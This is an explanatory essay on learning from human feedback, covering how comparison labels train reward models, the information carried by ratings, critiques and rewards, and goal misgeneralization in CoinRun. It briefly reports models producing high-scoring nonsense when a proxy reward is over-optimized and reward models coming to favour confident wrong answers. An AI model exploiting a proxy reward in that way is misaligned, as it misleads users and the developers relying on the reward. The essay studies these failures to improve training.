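# The expressiveness of human feedback and control over inductive biases in language models

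## How feedback reaches a language model and what it leaves open

Developers rely heavily on human feedback to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People called labellers judge the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they approved. A labeller typically sees two answers and marks the better one without saying why. The finished model then gets millions of questions that no labeller saw, and how it answers them depends on the general rule it learned from the labellers' choices. Usually many rules fit those choices, and which one the model learns depends heavily on tendencies it already had, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases.

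Feedback is more expressive when a person can choose from more possible judgements in giving it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons offer two, while a paragraph of criticism can express practically any number. People might hope that more expressive feedback would let them choose which rule a model learns, which now often depends on the model's biases. Judging whether it would requires some knowledge of how feedback changes a model.

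### From web text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first. The model reads a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$, pretraining maximizes a sum that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

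This formula contains no term for helpfulness. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of the resulting behavior. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

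The classic recipe for that further training comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers. The team then trained the base model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective and changes only the training text.

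Writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one, so in the next step people only judge answers. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team broke each ranking into pairs. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model produces "Definitely 12 minutes." and "About 6 minutes, then cool it in cold water." The contractor picks the second. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

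Getting from two numbers to a predicted choice takes an assumption about people. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the prevalent approach. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one,

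$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimizes the average surprise at the labellers' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the six-minute answer at 1.5 and the twelve-minute answer at −0.5, the gap is 2, and the formula gives an 88% probability that the labeller chooses the six-minute answer. If the labeller does, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 2.13, and training would have pulled the scores sharply together. A label can only widen or narrow this gap, and the formula has no term for the reason behind the choice.

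In the last step people drop out. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, answers 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective contains a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

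The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that without the penalty, language models often learn to output high-scoring nonsense.

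This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the starting model, reweighted by reward. With $\beta$ at 1, a lead of 2 points multiplies an answer's odds over its rival by about 7; with $\beta$ at 0.5, by about 55. But if two answers score the same, their relative odds stay exactly where the starting model had them. Casper and colleagues point to a proof that this kind of training amounts to Bayesian inference with the base model as the prior. So the pretrained model has a say at two points: it is the raw material of the reward model, and it settles whatever the reward leaves level. Real training only approximates the formula, but the pull is in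 the same direction.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) uses the same comparison labels but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the paper replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with an expression in terms of the policy.

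By 2026, according to Lambert, preference training is one part of a longer process that also includes much larger rounds of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs the code. Leading models go through many rounds of training, and other models often replace the human labellers. Preference training is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and the many small preferences that people find hard to quantify. A label that records only which response someone preferred explains least about these qualities.

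### Eight ways to judge one answer

A comparison is only one form of feedback. The table lists different forms, roughly from least to most expressive, each applied to the bad egg answer.

| Form | Feedback on "Definitely 12 minutes." | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Thumbs-down | What is wrong, and how badly |
| Comparison | "About 6 minutes, then cool it in cold water" is better | Whether the time, the tone, the length or the cooling tip decided it |
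| Rating | 2 out of 5 | What cost the other three points |
| Ranking | The six-minute answer first, "It depends on the egg" second, this one last | The reasons, and the distances between the places |
| Marked span | A red mark on "12 minutes" | The right time, and whether "Definitely" is acceptable |
| Edit | "Definitely 6 minutes." | Whether the labeller likes "Definitely" or merely left it alone |
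| Critique | "Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk; six is about right. And don't say 'definitely', since it depends on the size of the egg." | How far the point about certainty reaches beyond eggs |
| Written principle | "Give a typical figure and say what it depends on." | Which questions it covers, and whether 12 was wrong |

The order is rough because the forms differ in kind as well as in the amount of information they carry. A comparison has two possible outcomes, the same as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but it lets the labeller judge one answer against another. A ranking of three answers has six possible outcomes and a ranking of four has twenty-four, but Jiang and colleagues observe that a ranking omits both the strength of a preference and the reasons for it. A written principle doesn't directly evaluate the answer at hand, but it applies to thousands of others. Kaufmann and colleagues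 use "critique" for any verdict on a single piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, whereas in work on language models the word usually means free text, as it does in the table.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws on 141 papers to identify nine dimensions for describing feedback and seven qualities for judging it. These qualities conflict, which is why not everyone collects critiques, even though they are expressive. Expressiveness here means how well a form of feedback lets people convey what they mean, and researchers can study it by asking users or by watching which form they choose. Ease is how little effort and time the form demands. A thumbs-up takes a second, while the egg critique requires someone who knows about eggs and is willing to type.

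Feedback is precise if the same person gives the same feedback when shown the same thing again. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed outputs to be the most precise, because the labeller has a reference in view and doesn't have to invent anything. Demonstrations and free-form remarks can vary in far more ways. For example, someone asked for the egg critique again a week later might write only about cold water. Metz and colleagues base this expectation on how many ways each type of feedback can vary, and did not measure precision.

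Precise feedback can still be biased, meaning systematically wrong. People give more positive ratings than negative ones, and they tend to favour text that is long or looks expert. A labeller who always picks the longer answer is perfectly precise but biased. Feedback in words does not obviously fix this, since someone swayed by length can still write a sincere critique praising the answer's thoroughness.

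Informativeness, or how much the feedback contributes to updating the model, is the most interesting of the seven qualities for the question of generalization. Metz and colleagues suggest that feedback about a feature, such as a rule for cleaning wooden surfaces, may carry over more broadly than a verdict on one episode of cleaning. Their formal model also includes a translation step between the person and the reward, which turns the raw expression into a target and a value. This step is trivial for a button press. For language, one simple option they mention is a sentiment classifier that maps each remark to −1, 0 or +1. This would reduce the egg critique to a thumbs-down, so a system can collect very expressive feedback and still discard nearly all of its content before training begins.

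Casper and colleagues regard the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback as a fundamental limitation of the method, which better engineering can ease but not remove. They write that feedback in language can convey a lot per evaluation and so reduce ambiguity. But it is hard to fit a reward model to such feedback, because people speak imprecisely and cultures use language differently.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

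*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this ambiguity with CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

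During training, "reach the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward. When feedback fits several rules that disagree on new cases, it underdetermines the rule. Which rule the learner adopts then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to adopt one generalization rather than another when both fit the data. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but scores badly because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. They argue that almost every realistic task meets the preconditions for this, so whether it happens depends mostly on inductive biases. They guess that proxies tend to win when they are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward more often along the way.

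"Run right" is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. An agent that heads for tall walls would look much the same, so the researchers ran further experiments, which favoured "run right". The agent also responded slightly to the coin, missing it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

A second experiment shows a bias that doesn't involve position. The team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In about a hundred trials, it chose the gem, which matched the original target's colour but not its shape, 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward had favoured colour or shape, so neither choice was wrong until someone specified which they meant.

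People can break such ties without words, by changing the training levels. When only 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents learned to go for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But somebody has to notice the ambiguity before they can build levels that resolve it, and this is harder in a conversation about somebody's divorce than in CoinRun, where it is easy.

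In CoinRun the reward was also correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. This is misgeneralization, whereas in misspecification the reward itself is wrong. The distinction is less clear in preference training, because the reward is learned too. Casper and colleagues note that many reward models can fit the same correctly labelled data, even in the limit of infinite data, and that a policy can then misgeneralize even when the reward is right. They also give an example closer to chatbots. If sounding confident and being correct go together in the base model, the reward model will learn that confidence is good, and training will reinforce it. The egg labels are ambiguous in the same way, since a preference for "About 6 minutes, then cool it in cold water" fits a rule about accuracy, hedging, length or always adding a tip.

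When feedback is consistent with several generalizations, a model often still learns the one its developers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Their labellers even preferred outputs from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Limited feedback can therefore achieve a lot when the model has a good prior, and anyone arguing for richer feedback has to account for this.

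### The case for words, and its two halves

Jérémy Scheurer, Tomasz Korbak and Ethan Perez argued in 2023 that preference training takes in only low-resolution, binary information. A preference doesn't show whether a person liked a run because the agent reached the goal or because it moved to the right, which leaves room for goal misgeneralization. A person giving written feedback can say which. They also argued that people have refined language over thousands of years for cooperating with each other, and that language models have learned from enormous amounts of it, so written feedback uses concepts that both already know. On their view, this gives language useful inductive biases for generalizing. They also proposed an algorithm in which a model rewrites its answer in response to a critique and then trains on the rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested it in *Training Language Models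 with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023).

The first claim in the argument is that critiques carry more information than comparisons or ratings. The second, that critiques also give people more control over inductive bias, does not follow from the first. Control over inductive bias means the ability to choose which of the generalizations that fit the data a model adopts.

A detailed critique can still fail to show which of two rules the model should learn. A labeller might write three careful sentences about the egg's yolk without mentioning the word "Definitely". Even if the critique does distinguish the rules, the training method might lose that information. A rewritten answer shows the model what to say about this egg, but it may not include the labeller's reason. Conversely, training data can distinguish the rules without any explanation. The 2% of levels with a displaced coin steered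 the agent very effectively because the two rules lead to different behaviour on those levels.

A harder problem is that the model has to generalize from the critique. Scheurer, Korbak and Perez imagined a model that is told it should have run to the goal and concludes that it should always run to the goal. The critique was about one episode, and the model had to supply the "always" itself. A critique therefore moves the underdetermination to how the model reads and extends a remark. That may be a much better place for it if models extend remarks roughly as people do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on inductive bias as much as it did in the coin example.

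The two claims need different tests. To test the first, we can count the judgements that a form of feedback distinguishes, or check how well an outsider can recover what a labeller meant. Testing the second requires a setup like CoinRun, with training data that fit two rules equally well, an explanation that names the intended rule, and new cases where the two rules give different results. Better summaries from a model trained on critiques don't establish either claim, since better data of any sort might have produced the same improvement.

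## How many bits a rating or comparison carries

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that the toss of a fair coin resolves. The entropy of a label $Y$ is the average number of bits that someone learns from seeing it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y).$$

Entropy is highest when all possible labels are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels. A comparison can therefore carry at most 1 bit, a rating on a seven-point scale at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, and a ranking of four answers at most $\log_2 4! \approx 4.6$ bits.

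Real labels usually fall short of these ceilings. A labeller who gives half of all answers a 6 and splits the rest evenly between 5 and 7 supplies only 1.5 bits per rating. Rankings also carry less than one bit per pair. Ouyang and colleagues broke their rankings into pairs for training, and a ranking of four answers gives six pairs, but these carry fewer than six bits in total because some results follow from others. If A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C.

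Entropy also counts randomness. A labeller who tosses a coin produces a full bit per comparison, all of it useless. The more relevant quantity is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

the average amount by which seeing the label $Y$ reduces uncertainty about something else, $X$. This $X$ could be which answer is better, how much better it is, or which general rule the labeller has in mind. The same label can be informative about one of these and worthless for another.

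### What noise leaves of the bit

Suppose each of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks the better one with probability $p$. The label then carries

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which answer is better. At $p = 0.73$ this comes to about 0.16 bits, so 100,000 such labels carry at most 16,000 bits. That is 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text.

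| Chance of picking the better answer | Bits per label | Most that 100,000 labels can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 0.8 kilobytes |
| 73% | 0.16 | 2.0 kilobytes |
| 85% | 0.39 | 4.9 kilobytes |
| 95% | 0.71 | 8.9 kilobytes |
| 100% | 1 | 12.5 kilobytes |

The 73% figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment in training language models on human comparisons. It measures how often labellers agreed with each other about which of two summaries was better, not how often they were right. If each labeller is right with probability $p$ and they make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73% then implies that each is right 84% of the time, and a label carries 0.36 bits. But labellers may also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, in which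 case they can agree often while their labels carry little information about quality. The two-kilobyte figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time after discussing the cases together. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

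Asking several people about the same pair yields less information than asking each of them about a different pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If we treat the researchers' judgement as correct, the majority vote carries 0.22 bits, compared with 0.14 for one label. Three labels on three different pairs would have carried about 0.43 bits in total.

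A reward model trained on 100,000 labels can score a billion answers, but these scores add no information about people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the data processing inequality. If someone computes $Z$ from $Y$ without looking at $X$ again, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. A reward model's scores depend on the labels and on what the network learned in pretraining, so any information they contain about the labellers that wasn't already in the pretrained model must come from the labels. Sampling more answers from the policy adds no such information, because no person looks at them.

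This makes it puzzling that training through a reward model usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues proved that under idealized assumptions both routes have the same optimum, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. They then tested several explanations on a summarization task, using the same optimizer for both routes. The results best supported the explanation that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A simple reward function is easy to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If this is right, the reward model helps because it adds an inductive bias towards simple standards of judgement.

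### Differences that labellers overlook

The calculation so far gives every label the same error rate. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets it depend on how closely the labeller looks. The probability of choosing the second answer over the first is

$$P(\text{second}) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the second answer is by the standard the developer intends, once the labeller has considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ is the share of this difference that gets through to the choice. The default $\eta$ covers habits unrelated to quality, such as picking whichever answer comes second. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. Xing takes the idea from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information,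 and the multiplier is the inverse of the cost of that effort.

Suppose two fluent answers explain how to soft-boil an egg, but one also recommends reheating a cold egg in its shell in the microwave, where it can explode. A careful reader finds the safe answer much better, say by $\Delta = 2$, and picks it 88% of the time. A labeller who skims, with $\beta = 0.1$, picks it only 55% of the time. A reward model that assumes Bradley–Terry will estimate the gap from that 55% as 0.2, which is nearly a tie. In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value or because the difference is hidden, and the label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

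In the extreme case of no attention and no default, the label is a fair coin. Its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, and its mutual information with $\Delta$ is zero. This runs against a common intuition that even splits mark the most informative comparisons. When attention is low but not zero, Xing shows that

$$I(\Delta; C) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

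where $C$ is the label and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Because attention enters as a square, a labeller who pays half as much attention supplies a quarter of the information.

The same square determines how many labels it takes to settle a single pair. Suppose an analyst knows that the answers differ by $\delta$ and wants to find out which is better, with at most a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. The two possibilities predict slightly different label frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions measures how quickly labels separate them. It equals $\beta\delta\tanh(\beta\delta/2)$ per label, which is never more than $(\beta\delta)^2/2$, and it adds up over independent labels. To reach error rate $\alpha$, the total has to be at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$. Since each label adds no more than $(\beta\delta)^2/2$, the number of labels $n$ has to satisfy

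$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{(\beta\delta)^2}.$$

For the skimmed egg answers, $\beta\delta = 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. With a 5% error rate, the bound is $4 \times 0.81 / 0.04 = 81$, so this one pair needs at least 81 labels. Majority vote, the best possible test here, needs about 270, whereas three would have been enough if the labellers had paid full attention.

Xing extends the argument to a choice among $M$ equally likely reward functions. If label $t$ can separate any two of them by at most $d_t$ nats, the probability of choosing the wrong one is at least

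$$1 - \frac{\sum_t d_t + \ln 2}{\ln M}.$$

With 1,024 candidates and labels as weak as in the egg example ($d_t = 0.02$), getting the error down to 10% takes at least 278 labels. If attention falls to a tenth of its level in that example, the minimum is nearly 28,000. The bound also holds when the learner picks each question based on previous answers, so choosing questions cleverly only helps if it leads people to notice more.

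The model is a theory of labelling, and nobody can infer $\beta$ from a set of preference labels. Xing therefore used data from an older perception experiment in which the true gap was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap (its direction and size together), but only 0.0001 bits about the size alone. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Sensitivity to the gap varied sixfold between participants. Judging angles is very different from judging advice, but annotation platforms typically record response times already, so developers could get more information from each comparison without asking labellers to do anything more.

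### Whether comparisons make learning harder

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that for a wide class of problems, learning from comparisons is little or no harder than learning from rewards, even though a comparison carries less information. The rewards of two answers determine which is better, but a single comparison doesn't reveal the rewards.

Their method puts an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of the reward functions that still fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour and these functions roughly agree on it, the interface returns that value without asking people. Otherwise, it has people compare the behaviour with a fixed baseline several times and converts the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a behaviour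 that wins 88% of the time has a reward 2 points higher than the baseline's. The algorithm then needs no more training than it would with true rewards, and the number of questions to people depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long the algorithm trains.

Converting wins to points relies on noise in people's choices. People who never made mistakes would choose the better behaviour every time, whether it was better by 0.1 points or by 10, and Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. It can also be impossible to identify if the curve linking reward gaps to choices is unknown, even when there are only two candidate curves. Wang and colleagues' optimistic theorem assumes a known curve, while Xing's attention multiplier in effect gives every pair its own curve, so both results can be true. How far the theorem applies to real labellers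 depends on whether their mistakes follow a stable pattern that developers know. If attention varies from pair to pair, even unlimited comparisons can produce a wrong ranking.

Wang and colleagues also prove that asking people to rank $K$ items at once can cut the number of questions by a factor of about $K$, but they doubt this would happen in practice. The proof treats one ranking as a batch of independent comparisons, and someone who sees several copies of the same two items in a list is unlikely to judge each pair independently.

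*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about perfect comparisons. It treats post-training as learning which of a model's existing skills to use on which question, when the model can't tell all questions apart. It proves that for any pretrained model, there is some objective on which training with unlimited, error-free comparisons falls short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. In one example, the strategy with the highest total value never gives the best answer to any single question. Standard preference training selects a strategy that wins more often instead, because the comparisons don't record how much each win is worth.

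### One bit per episode

Information about people that reaches the reward must still reach the policy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, called an episode, and then receives a single reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward is often 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that such training supplies about one bit per episode, however long the answer, whereas supervised training supplies information with every token. On this estimate, a run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, and the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided at most 5.3 million bits.

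If feedback carries so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The smallest standard version added about 3 million weights to a model with 8 billion, yet in reinforcement learning on mathematics it did as well as training the whole model. This fits the one-bit estimate but doesn't prove it, because 3 million weights could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

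It may seem that an update to billions of weights must contain more than one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) gives a short proof that it does not, at least about the task. The update from one episode $\tau$ has the form

$$\hat g = (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline. The long vector on the right depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Only $r$ depends on the unknown correct answer, so by the data processing inequality the update carries at most the entropy of $r$, which is 1 bit. The post also finds a tighter limit for several attempts at one problem. If there is a single right answer, then $K$ attempts carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, because the rewards can show which of up to $K$ different answers was right, or that none was. For 32 attempts this is about 5 bits, which would reduce the 320,000 bits to some 50,000.

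Other kinds of feedback have higher limits. A checker that marks each of $T$ tokens as right or wrong can supply up to $T$ bits. A demonstration supplies $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, where $\alpha$ is the model's chance of producing a correct answer unaided, so an example that the model would produce once in a million tries supplies about 20 bits. But developers who find such examples by sampling the model and keeping the successes learn at most about one bit per attempt.

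The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares these rates with pretraining. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. Reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long chains of reasoning, and possibly less than 1 bit per million tokens on long agentic tasks. The rate is even lower when success is very likely or very unlikely. At a success rate of 99%, an episode carries 0.08 bits on average.

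Reinforcement learning often improves models quickly even though it provides few bits. One explanation is that those bits concern exactly what the developer wants to improve, while next-token prediction also has to account for wording and trivia. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of the exact phrasing of a hastily written internet comment, which has very little value to most users. It also warns that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

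*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) supports this answer with an argument and an experiment. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to learn the phrasing along with the method. With rewards, features that lead to success correlate with high reward over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Reinforcement learning should therefore work better when the model has very little room to store what it learns. The team trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) on top of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which was kept frozen. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%.

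A method for solving word problems cannot fit in 26 bytes, so the pretrained model must have had most of the ability already, and those 208 bits selected a way of using it. Morris and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen for the same task, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. How much a bit of feedback can achieve evidently depends on what the model can already do.

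A program that checks a sum in these mathematical tasks is almost always right, but the learned reward model used in preference training is only as good as its labels and its generalization from them. Its scores have many decimal places, so an episode can carry more than one bit about the reward model. But the whole process can't pass on more information about the labellers than the labels contained. The 100,000 noisy labels in the earlier calculation held at most 16,000 bits, which even one-bit episodes could in principle transmit in 16,000 answers. So for human preferences, the step from people to the reward model probably limits the information more than the step from the reward model to the language model.

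### Improvement without information

A model can improve even when the reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of the open model OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They prove that the mutual information between the reward and the correctness of an answer is then zero.

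Random rewards raised the accuracy of a version from the end of the main pretraining phase by only 4.3 percentage points on average, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. For a version from shortly afterwards, when pretraining had moved on to a more selective mix of texts, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Picking the best of eight runs by its test score adds up to 3 bits of information about correctness, but the average involves no such selection. The effect was erratic across twelve versions from this later phase, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

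Test questions leaking into the pretraining data, which other researchers had blamed for similar results, can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. Another theory was that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. To test it, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of the model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later version still improved more, gaining 13.7 points versus 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 versus 0.6 with the other, so the difference must come from the model rather than the feedback.

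A further experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In some runs, a hint about the type of task was apparently enough to strengthen useful habits the model already had.

These experiments used arithmetic tasks, and a similar effect in preference training would have to be tested separately. But they show that a higher score after training on feedback is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the feedback's content. A control run with shuffled or random labels would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on that content.

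### What counts in a critique

At 3 bits per token, the earlier critique of the egg answer, which is about 30 tokens long, could carry around 90 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect comparison. But many of those 90 bits reflect only the choice of wording, since "12 min is too long" makes much the same point as "Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk". If the critique only conveys which of sixteen boiling times is right and whether "definitely" is acceptable, it carries 5 bits, which is still about thirty times as much as a comparison from a labeller who is right 73% of the time.

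The learner may not use all 5 bits. A three-way sentiment classifier keeps at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. A system that learns to predict the critique word by word learns the phrasing as well as the judgement, a difficulty Morris and colleagues describe for demonstrations. The labeller's attention limits critiques too. A labeller who overlooked the advice about the microwave can write a long paragraph that contains no information about it.

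Accurate information may still not distinguish the intended goal from another that fits the same data. In CoinRun, deciding between "reach the coin" and "run right" takes one bit, but a million episodes with the coin by the right-hand wall do not provide that bit. One level with the coin elsewhere is logically enough to provide it, though a learner with a strong bias may need many such levels before its behaviour changes.

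## What comparisons cannot determine

When two qualities of an answer always occur together, preference labels can't determine which one the reward model should favour, just as the CoinRun levels couldn't determine which goal the agent should learn. Even with unlimited comparisons from a careful labeller, part of the rule that the reward model learns would have to come from something other than the comparisons.

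### Accuracy and confidence

Suppose the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its accuracy $a$ and how confident it sounds, $c$:

$$r = w_a\,a + w_c\,c.$$

Suppose a labeller cares only about accuracy, so the true reward weights on accuracy and confidence, $(w_a, w_c)$, are (2, 0). But in every training pair, the more accurate answer also sounds more confident, by the same amount. If one answer leads by $d$ on both features, the gap in reward is $(w_a + w_c)\,d$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited labels determine this gap exactly. When $d = 1$, the better answer wins 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2, so the weights must add up to 2. The labels determine only this sum, so weights of (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) predict them equally well.

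A learner biased towards small weights will choose (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over the true weights (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4. Suppose the first answer in a new pair is more accurate by 1 but less confident by 1.5. The true weights give it a lead of $2 \times 1 + 0 \times (-1.5) = 2$, while the learner's weights give it a lead of $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1.5) = -0.5$. The labeller would choose the first answer 88% of the time, but the reward model predicts 38%. Training on the reward model's scores would make the policy more likely to give confident wrong answers.

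Ordinary training produces a bias towards small weights when both weights start at zero, without anyone building it in. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature. The two differences are always equal, so the weights move together and reach (1, 1). Equal updates also preserve any initial difference between the weights. If pretraining left the learner with weights of (0, 1), which favour confidence, it ends up at (0.5, 1.5) and gives the new pair a gap of −1.75. More labels don't help, because the updates stop once the weights sum to 2.

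The labels narrow the possible weights to a line, $w_a + w_c = 2$, and the inductive bias determines which point on it the learner chooses. Suppose the labeller adds, "I chose it because it was correct; the tone did not matter." If the learner takes this to mean $w_c = 0$, only (2, 0) is left. This explanation would not be enough to determine the weights without the labels, because it doesn't specify how strongly accuracy counts.

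Pairs that differ in accuracy but not in confidence would also resolve the ambiguity. As with the displaced coins, though, the developers would first have to suspect a problem. A labeller who writes explanations might mention the problem without being asked.

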